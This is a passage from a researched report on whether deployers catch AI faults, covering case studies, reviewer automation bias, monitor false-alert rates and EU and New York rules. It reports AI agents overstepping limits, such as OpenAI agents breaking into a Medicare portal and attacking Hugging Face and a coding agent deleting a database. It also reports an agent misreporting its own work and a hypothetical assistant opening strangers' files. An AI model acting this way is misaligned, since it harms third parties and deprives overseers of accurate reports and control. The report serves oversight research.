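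Neither Deloitte, which deployed the AI, nor the department, its customer, caught the false references before publication, though checking whether a book exists takes a minute. Rudge caught them because he knew the field. If the report had stayed confidential, as consultants' reports often do, he would never have seen it.

A third example is chatbots that answered voters' questions before the November 2026 US midterms. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports on tests of seven chatbots for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

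Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The objection is reasonable in principle, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers. The companies may have had their own error rates, but voters who wanted to see an error rate before the election had to get it from the nonprofit.

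In all three cases, an outsider could see the output and compare it with a public source. Outsiders can't do this for most of a refund assistant's work, because only the retailer and one customer see each decision.

### Klarna's return to human agents

The payments company Klarna measured more than most deployers do. In February 2024 it announced that its new assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna published outcome metrics as well as these usage figures. It reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and that people got their problem solved in less than two minutes instead of 11.

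In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. He said that it had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna kept its AI assistant, so press reports that it had given up on AI customer service were exaggerated.

This is a rare case of a deployer publicly criticizing its own use of AI, but it's hard to learn much from it because Siemiatkowski gave no figures for the drop in quality. Service may have got worse after the first month. The original comparison may also have made the assistant look better than it was, if it handled simpler questions, which are easier for a machine to finish and leave customers happier. Randomly assigning similar customers to the assistant or a human would have ruled that out. Or service may not have got worse at all,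 and Klarna decided that offering a human was good for its brand.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

The failures so far were mostly ordinary errors, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It was running inside OpenAI, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

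OpenAI detected the breach. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of it from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
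| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach by searching old records, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No alarm had stopped the agent at the time. The company then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, and it sent the warning to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody read it for a day and a half. Detection took at most 54 of the 92 days, and passing on the news took the rest.

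Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on September 24, Australian time. He described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive that he was disappointed by the delay, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), which also reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and OpenAI's review had found no sign that the agent read patients' records. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

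In July 2026, a month after the Medicare breach, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This time the victim noticed first. The New York Times' *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library* reports that Hugging Face announced it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous system, without naming OpenAI. OpenAI didn't notice for about a week, by which time Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to unnamed people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

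The attack on Hugging Face lasted days, which gave the company more chances to spot it. The agent broke into the Medicare portal within about an hour, early in the morning. Hugging Face is also a technology company and may have been watching its systems more closely than an agency watches a statistics website.

OpenAI was both provider and deployer in these incidents. It had the model, the agent's complete records and a security team, yet it found one breach weeks late and reportedly didn't notice the other until it was over. A retailer running an agent from an outside supplier would usually have fewer of these resources.

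### Waymo's crashes and a road closure

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has far better numbers than any of these organizations. Crashes are easy to count because they damage cars, often bring the police, and leave a record. Waymo can also compare its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but it measured an outcome, used a large sample, and estimated what would have happened with human drivers.

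On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets.

The closure added nothing to Waymo's crash count, and the company's statistics and the regulator's decision can both be right. The statistics are good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. The regulator was considering whether the cars obey police and respect barriers, and a car can repeatedly fail at this before anyone gets hurt. Waymo may well track such failures privately, but that hardly mattered in this case because the highway patrol was in a position to see the failure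 itself.

### What the public record leaves out

Here are the same cases, arranged by who found the fault:

| Fault | Found by | Figures the company or city had made public |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Researchers at a hospital that had the model | Epic's AUC of 0.76–0.83 |
| Klarna's lower quality of service | The deployer | Satisfaction, repeat inquiries, speed |
| Medicare breach | The deployer, in old records | None known |
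| Hugging Face attack | The victim | None known |
| MyCity chatbot | Journalists | None cited |
| Deloitte's false references | An academic reader | None known |
| Chatbots' voting answers | A nonprofit | None cited |
| Waymo at the road closure | Probably the highway patrol | Injury crashes per mile |

Outsiders or victims found five of the eight failures. A list like this can't show that deployers miss most of their own faults, because journalists publish the faults they find and deployers usually fix theirs without announcing them. The Microsoft team whose early internal release "was not good" caught the failure as it should have, and the public knows about it only because researchers happened to interview one of the engineers.

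Public records can be badly misleading about who finds AI faults, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group of companies finds 600 faults in its AI systems in a year and publishes six of them. Outsiders find another 50 and publish 30. Outsiders then account for 83 percent of the 36 published cases, although the companies found 12 times as many faults overall.

Now suppose the companies find only 60 faults but publish 10 percent of them, which is also six, and outsiders do the same as before. The public record still has 36 cases, 83 percent of them found by outsiders, but this time nobody has noticed 890 of the faults. Someone who reads only the published cases can't tell whether companies catch 60 percent of their faults, as in the first case, or 6 percent, as in the second.

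The record can also be wrong about who knew first. A swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Anyone compiling incidents from headlines would wrongly credit journalists with the discovery. Presto's executives also knew how much of their drive-through "AI" was human labor long before the SEC described it.

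The published cases are also skewed towards systems that outsiders can see. Anyone with a browser could use New York's chatbot, and Deloitte's report was on a government website. A tool that sorts job applications or flags insurance claims could be wrong just as often for years without a reporter ever getting to try it. A lack of reported failures is therefore weak evidence that such tools work.

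Even if these cases aren't typical, they show that deployers, like New York, can miss faults that an outsider finds with a handful of questions. Deployers can also know about a fault and leave the system running, or take weeks to warn the people affected. A company can publish excellent results on one measure while its system fails on another.

A researcher could estimate what share of their faults deployers catch by using a method that biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in the next catch are marked. A retailer could keep a private log of every fault it finds in its refund assistant, while independent testers pose as customers over the same month and record the faults they find. Suppose the retailer logs 90 faults and the testers find 40, of which 30 are already in the log. The retailer has then caught three-quarters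 of the faults that the testers found, which suggests a total of 90 ÷ 0.75, or 120. If only 10 of the 40 were in the log, the retailer's share would be a quarter and the estimated total would be 360.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. But both sides would tend to find the obvious faults, so the estimate would make the retailer look more alert than it is. It would also miss faults that customers can't see, such as an assistant probing another company's server while giving every tester the right refund.

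## What a deployer needs in order to catch misbehaving AI

Until someone runs a study like that, nobody can say what share of their AI systems' faults deployers catch. But it is possible to work out what catching one requires. Suppose the refund assistant occasionally opens the files of customers who have nothing to do with the request it is handling. The refunds are all correct, so no customer complains. To catch and end this, the retailer has to meet six conditions:

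| Condition | How the retailer could fall short |
|---|---|
| It keeps records | It saves the conversations but not which files the assistant opened |
| It has defined failure | Its rules cover how much the assistant may refund but not whose files it may open |
| It checks the true result | The reviewer reads the assistant's own summary, which mentions one customer |
| It reviews enough cases | None of the affected cases is in the sample |
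| The reviewer recognizes the fault | The reviewer sees the extra files and assumes they are related orders |
| Someone can and will stop the system | The manager doesn't want to switch it off before Christmas |

If a deployer meets each of the six conditions 80 percent of the time, and the conditions are independent, it meets all six 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). Meeting one condition every time raises this only to 33 percent. To meet all six 80 percent of the time, it would have to meet each one about 96 percent of the time.

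Treating the conditions as independent is a simplification, because an organization that does one of these things well tends to do the others well too. In the 2024 hospital survey, 66 percent of hospitals checked most of their models for accuracy and 53 percent monitored most of them. If the two practices were unrelated, about 35 percent of hospitals would have done both, but at least 47 percent did. In the extreme case, the same 80 percent of deployers would meet all six conditions and the rest would meet none, so the result would be 80 percent instead of 26. A fault that never appears in a sample can also be discovered in other ways, such as through a complaint.

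### Records, rules and results

A transcript is enough to check what an assistant said, but to check what it did, the retailer also needs a log of every request the assistant sent to another system, each reply, and the assistant's permissions at the time. Deloitte found that 21 percent of the companies it surveyed had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74 percent planned to deploy agents within two years. The companies judged their own maturity, and governance covers more than logs, so some companies without a mature model may still keep good records.

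Companies also seem to disagree about what counts as a failure. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, cites an October study by the standards body BSI in which three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year. Fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. But in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), only roughly 8 percent of about 500 organizations surveyed the previous winter reported AI-related incidents. The surveys covered different people at different times, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference between the words "failure" and "incident". An employee who notices the assistant opening the wrong files also has to guess whether that counts if nobody has told her whether to report it.

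The third condition is easy to miss because agents describe their own work fluently. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent that operates a web browser. One participant had it order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

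The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, a retailer would be safer relying on the database's own access log than on a better summary from the assistant.

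### How a sample misses a rare fault

Suppose the assistant opens a stranger's file in one case out of 10,000, and the retailer handles 2,000 cases a month. The chance that this happens at least once in a given month is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If staff review a random 5 percent of cases, or 100 a month, they will come across the fault about once every 100 months, or more than eight years.

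Suppose that 1,000 similar retailers use the same assistant. Together they handle two million cases a month, 200 of which contain the fault. If every retailer reviews 5 percent of its cases, the reviewers will see about ten of the 200, most likely at ten different companies. Each of those companies will have one strange case and little reason to think it is part of a pattern.

A clean sample is less reassuring than it looks. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of finding no faults in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean cases the retailer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 3/*n*:

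| Clean cases | Time needed at 100 a month | The fault rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 month | 3 in 100 |
| 1,200 | 1 year | 1 in 400 |
| 30,000 | 25 years | 1 in 10,000 |

The figures in the table apply only if reviewers recognize every fault they see. If they recognize 40 percent, a year in which they find no faults rules out only fault rates above 1 in 160.

Reviewing every case would solve the sampling problem, but it is rarely worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates the break-even point for an AI reviewer that checks financial statements drafted by AI. A full check takes nine three-minute lookups, or 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes, so full checking is worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts (27/600) contain an error. Similarly, if checking a case takes the retailer three minutes and one case in 10,000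 has the fault, checking every case is worthwhile only if each fault would lose the retailer more than 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours, of work. Opening a stranger's file might do the stranger a good deal of harm without harming the retailer at all.

Even a modest reliability target can require a lot of human review, and a system's accuracy may not show how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of cases for one system and 29.6 percent for the other. At those rates, a retailer with 2,000 cases a month would have to review 784 with the first system and 592 with the second.

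A deployer can catch many more faults by choosing where to look than by looking at random. In the *Counting the Bandages* experiment, the AI reviewer caught 32 percent of planted errors with one lookup, about twice what a random lookup would have caught. It caught 48 percent with three lookups and all of them with nine. The experiment used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups and tested one AI model, not people. But the retailer can still apply the principle. Its software could compare every file the assistant opens with the order in the customer's request and send any mismatch to a person. This would cover all 2,000 cases at little cost. It would catch only the kinds of faults someone has thought of, so the retailer would still need to check a random sample for others.

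### What reviewers miss

People who check a machine's work tend to accept its output and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

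Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether the code was right. Time spent on a task was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

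Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though each of those groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their results. This suggests that feedback helps, although practice may explain some of the gain.

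A third of the tasks in that experiment had a hidden defect. In real use, faults are usually much rarer, and that rarity makes people worse at spotting them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Other researchers have found the same effect in radiology and airport baggage screening.

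Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. When Epping and colleagues combined seven students' answers by majority vote, the group missed slightly more of the rare cancerous cells than the average student did. When each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is wrong even more often. A retailer would do better to investigate any case that even one reviewer flags. Three independent reviewers who each miss 51 percent of faults would all miss a given fault 13 percent of the time. In practice they would miss more, because people looking at similar cases make similar mistakes. Investigating every flag would also mean more false alarms.

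AI reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a finding that, for this reason, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Combining human and AI reviewers may work better. In another study it cites, an AI agent and human auditors checked 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86 percent. A third check of the disagreements showed that each side had caught errors the other missed.

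Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with physicians who had completed such training. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, the course took 20 hours, and the 44 physicians then diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The newsletter AI-Rx gives the average diagnostic score as 84.9 percent with correct advice and 14 percentage points lower with flawed advice. It attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to the AI, so the trial measured the harm from bad advice, not from AI in general.

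An earlier experiment with mammograms showed a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated images alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would probably tolerate.

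### Reviewers in their own jobs

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. Participants lose nothing by approving a bad answer, while a radiologist at work has to consider the patient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, as one would expect from people with little at stake.

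*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this objection. Among the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Three other studies tested experts on realistic tasks and did find bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. Several of the studies that found strong bias had used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Thirteen studies aren't many, but the pattern suggests that laboratory results overstate how often a professional would accept an AI's error.

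A trial in real clinics supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by physicians who didn't. The two sets were barely distinguishable statistically, so the physicians probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But this doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes, because the notes would also have looked alike if the chatbot was usually right.

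Deployers have an advantage when their reviewers know the job. A returns clerk remembers that the shop extended its deadline at Christmas, and a ward nurse knows which patient has been getting worse since the morning. Neither the provider nor an outside auditor knows these things. The advantage is greatest for ordinary errors in the clerk's own work. But she may not know which files the assistant has permission to open, so she could miss misbehaviour in the database.

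The advantage may also shrink with long use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand their work to agents gradually lose the skills they need to check it. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests. They recommend that deployers rotate reviewers, teach them to recognize signs of fatigue, and make sure they keep practicing the underlying job. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation.

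### When the law requires a human check

Laws often rely on human review without evidence that it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. He found that some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an official could comply by approving every recommendation unread. Others let officials override the algorithm, but most studies found that people choose poorly which recommendations to override. A third group calls for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

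Green thinks such policies can be harmful as well as ineffective, because they make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and shift the blame for its mistakes from the agency's leaders to the employee who approved them. He cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But his review also includes a case in Pennsylvania where staff using a child-welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors. He was also writing about algorithms that predict or recommend, before agents that act on their own were common.

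He would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed human check works. The public would then review the agency's justification. A retailer could test its own human check by slipping cases with known faults into its reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch 12 of 30, the retailer knows it can't treat their approval as proof that nothing is wrong.

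Planted cases may also make reviewers more alert. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20 percent in the real work but varied it in the practice images, which came with feedback. Reviewers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous than when 20 percent were. Asking reviewers for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

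### Stopping the system

A reviewer who recognizes the fault still needs someone to act on it in time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes ways to measure how much of the checking of agents AI companies have left to other AI, divides the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to an alert, from the alert to human review, and from the review to a remedy. A surge of alerts can lengthen the second part even if every alert is accurate. With a monthly review, a new fault at the retailer could run for four weeks before anyone looks.

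Sometimes an AI does damage faster than any reviewer could stop it. Mills mentions a coding agent that, in April 2026, deleted a company's database and all its backups in nine seconds. Only a limit set in advance, such as withholding permission to delete backups, would have prevented that.

When there is time, it helps if one person clearly has the authority to switch the system off. McKinsey rated how developed organizations' responsible AI practices were on a four-level scale. Organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI, such as a dedicated AI governance team, averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without one. Part of that difference may be circular, since having an owner is itself a sign of developed practices. McKinsey also found that almost 60 percent of respondents whose organizations had experienced an incident rated the response as satisfactory or worse. If 8 percent of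 500 organizations had incidents, that finding covers only about 40 organizations.

The authority to shut a system down isn't enough if the person who has it would rather keep the system running. New York City left its chatbot online for nearly two years after published evidence showed that it gave wrong answers.

### Does a company that skips measurement also skip safety checks?

Many deployers don't know whether their AI brings a return, but that doesn't directly show that they would miss misbehaviour, because a company can monitor what its AI does without measuring its benefits, or the reverse. A bank might log and restrict everything an agent does because its auditors insist, and have no idea whether the agent saves any time. A retailer might know the exact share of refunds its assistant gets right without noticing that the assistant also reads strangers' files.

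The retailer's case is more worrying for safety. An outcome metric can expose unreliability, but a fault in one case out of 10,000 barely changes it, and a fault that leaves the refund correct doesn't change it at all. A system can meet every target while exceeding its permissions, and it might even meet its targets more easily if the extra files help it settle requests faster.

Measuring whether an AI feature works and catching its misbehavior require some of the same things. To measure whether its AI assistant handles refunds correctly, a retailer has to keep logs, compare the assistant's claims with the ledger, and make someone responsible for the result. Adding a check on the assistant's file access is then a small job. A company that counts only tokens and active users would have to start from nothing. Missing outcome metrics are therefore a reason to ask about a deployer's safety checks,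 but not proof that it lacks them.

Survey evidence offers some support for a link between measuring AI's impact and guarding against its misbehavior. Tinkoff and colleagues found that AI high performers were twice as likely as other respondents to have a process for measuring impact, and much more likely to report working to mitigate unauthorized or unintended actions by AI. But this finding compares two groups of companies and doesn't show that the same companies within each group do both. Good management could also explain both habits.

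The same surveys show that many deployers take the risks seriously. In McKinsey's trust survey, 74 percent of respondents considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the main obstacle to using agents more widely. Some companies may be holding agents back for that reason, which protects the public even when nobody has detected a fault.

However, McKinsey found that in almost every category, fewer respondents were actively mitigating risks than considered them relevant. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, respondents chose from a list of risks that included inaccuracy and unauthorized action. Even among the high performers, no more than 56 percent said they were "working to mitigate" any one of them, and that phrase could mean anything from blocking forbidden actions to discussing them in a meeting.

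### What a provider can see across its customers

The 1,000 retailers have 200 faults a month between them, so each sees almost none. If they all run the same model on the provider's computers, the provider could search two million cases for the same odd behaviour and recognize in a day a pattern that a single retailer would need decades to establish. A provider whose customers run the model on their own machines can't do this, and contracts or privacy law may prevent other providers from reading what their customers send.

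The provider also has to find 200 faulty cases among two million. Suppose it uses an AI monitor that catches 90 percent of faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent cases. The monitor would flag 180 real faults and about 20,000 innocent cases, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Human reviewers couldn't check that many. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* puts the share of agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01 percent, which would be fewer than 200 of these two million cases. To keep false alerts to about 200, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one innocent case in 10,000.

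The paper therefore proposes that AI companies plant flaws and report how many get past both the monitors and the people. Deployers could use the results to judge how much they can rely on the provider's checks, although planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

Even a perfect search of the provider's records would leave some cases undecided. The provider can see that the assistant asked for a second customer's file, but not whether the two customers share an address and had their parcels mixed up. The retailer can check this quickly. If it finds that the assistant had no reason to open the file and tells the provider, the provider can use that case to look for similar requests at the other 999 companies.

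## What makes deployers measure and monitor

A retailer can investigate one odd file request in a few minutes, but someone there needs a reason to do it. That reason could come from a law, a budget, a contract, an insurer or the AI provider. Each leads a deployer to record different things, and a company can satisfy some of them without learning whether its AI works.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

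The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission counts software that matches and ranks job candidates among them. The Commission's online text of *Article 26* lists what an employer that deploys such software has to do:

- Use the system according to the provider's instructions, and monitor it on the basis of those instructions.
- Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
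- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- Inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend the system, if it has reason to think that normal use poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities, of any serious incident.

An employer that did all this would have records, a competent reviewer and someone able to stop the system. It wouldn't necessarily have a baseline, and Article 26 doesn't set a number of cases to check. What the employer monitors also depends on the provider's instructions. If those cover error messages but not the good applicants the software rejects, the employer can comply fully and never learn about those applicants.

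*Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyze data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. Some of this data "may be provided by deployers", but those that keep few records won't have much to supply.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A rule like this would have shortened the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. It wouldn't have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, because the deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware.

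Reporting incidents can also hurt the deployer. Incident reports often lead authorities to act, and their measures can include recalls, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. A deployer that looks hard for faults may therefore lose a tool that a less careful competitor keeps. Penalties for failing to monitor could offset this, but only if someone inspects deployers. An inspector could start by asking for last month's logs and the name of the person who read them.

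### Features outside the rules

The refund assistant is not high-risk under the Act. Apart from AI in certain regulated products, only the uses listed in Annex III are high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe that list as exhaustive. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The Commission's examples for *Essential Services* include software that decides who qualifies for public benefits. If a retailer used the same model for shop refunds, with the same error rate, Article 26 wouldn't require it to keep logs. Inbox summaries, writing assistants and most coding tools are outside the rules for the same reason, unless the provider intends them for a listed use.

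The draft guidelines do rule out some ways of avoiding the high-risk class. A provider can't take a system out of the class just by adding a human reviewer, and several linked agents count as one system if together they serve a listed purpose. Article 6 exempts systems that do narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work, unless they profile people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it has to document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

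Some of the Act's other rules do apply to the refund assistant. For example, customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, and the retailer must help its staff understand the technology. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a July 2026 amendment softened the staff duty, so companies must now support staff in reaching a sufficient level of knowledge rather than ensure that they reach it. Neither duty requires a retailer to count its wrongful refusals.

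The same amendment postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 26. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers only Chapter III, so it doesn't affect Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter. But the monitoring under Article 72 is meant to check whether systems comply with Chapter III, so it can achieve little until the postponed rules apply. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until September 2, 2027, three months before the first deadline.

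The rules start in December 2027 and will cover most systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly (Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the clause). This gives providers a reason to launch before that date. Until the duties apply, nobody can test whether they change what deployers record.

### New York's law on hiring tools

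A New York City law already covers the same kind of software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year, and to post a summary of the results. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool advances divided by the share for the group with the highest share. If the tool advances 60 of 100 men and 54 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.54 ÷ 0.60, or 0.9. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool picks good employees.

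For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13 (3 percent).

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

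Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post the results. A published ratio of 0.7 could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost more than the city's fines. Employers who expect a bad result therefore have a reason not to measure at all, because the law would require them to publish it.

The audits that did appear varied in quality. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed all 116 audits they could find by November 2024, which came from 44 reports. The law lets employers pool their data, so a company can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. Where there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. Some used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores, so their audits show nothing about what the tool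 does to real people. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published case of it failing a tool.

Missing data was a bigger problem, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 54 of 150 women and the ratio is 0.6. If the tool advanced all 50 women, the ratio is about 1.16. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70 percent could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and under a milder assumption the share falls to 28 percent.

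The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years, and called enforcement "ineffective". State auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors also found at least 17 potential problems among 32 companies where the department had found only one.

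All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. An employer that published a poor audit could therefore attract a review, while one that published nothing would be reviewed only if somebody complained.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and most of the test complaints had gone astray, so this was closer to an absence of measurement than a measured absence. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

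The law probably had some effect. At least 116 audits became public, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in the city. But employers have little reason to publish anything if they can decide that a rule doesn't apply to them and are unlikely to face an inspection. The EU's version should be harder to avoid, because a provider that claims an exemption has to write down why.

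### Rules for government's own AI

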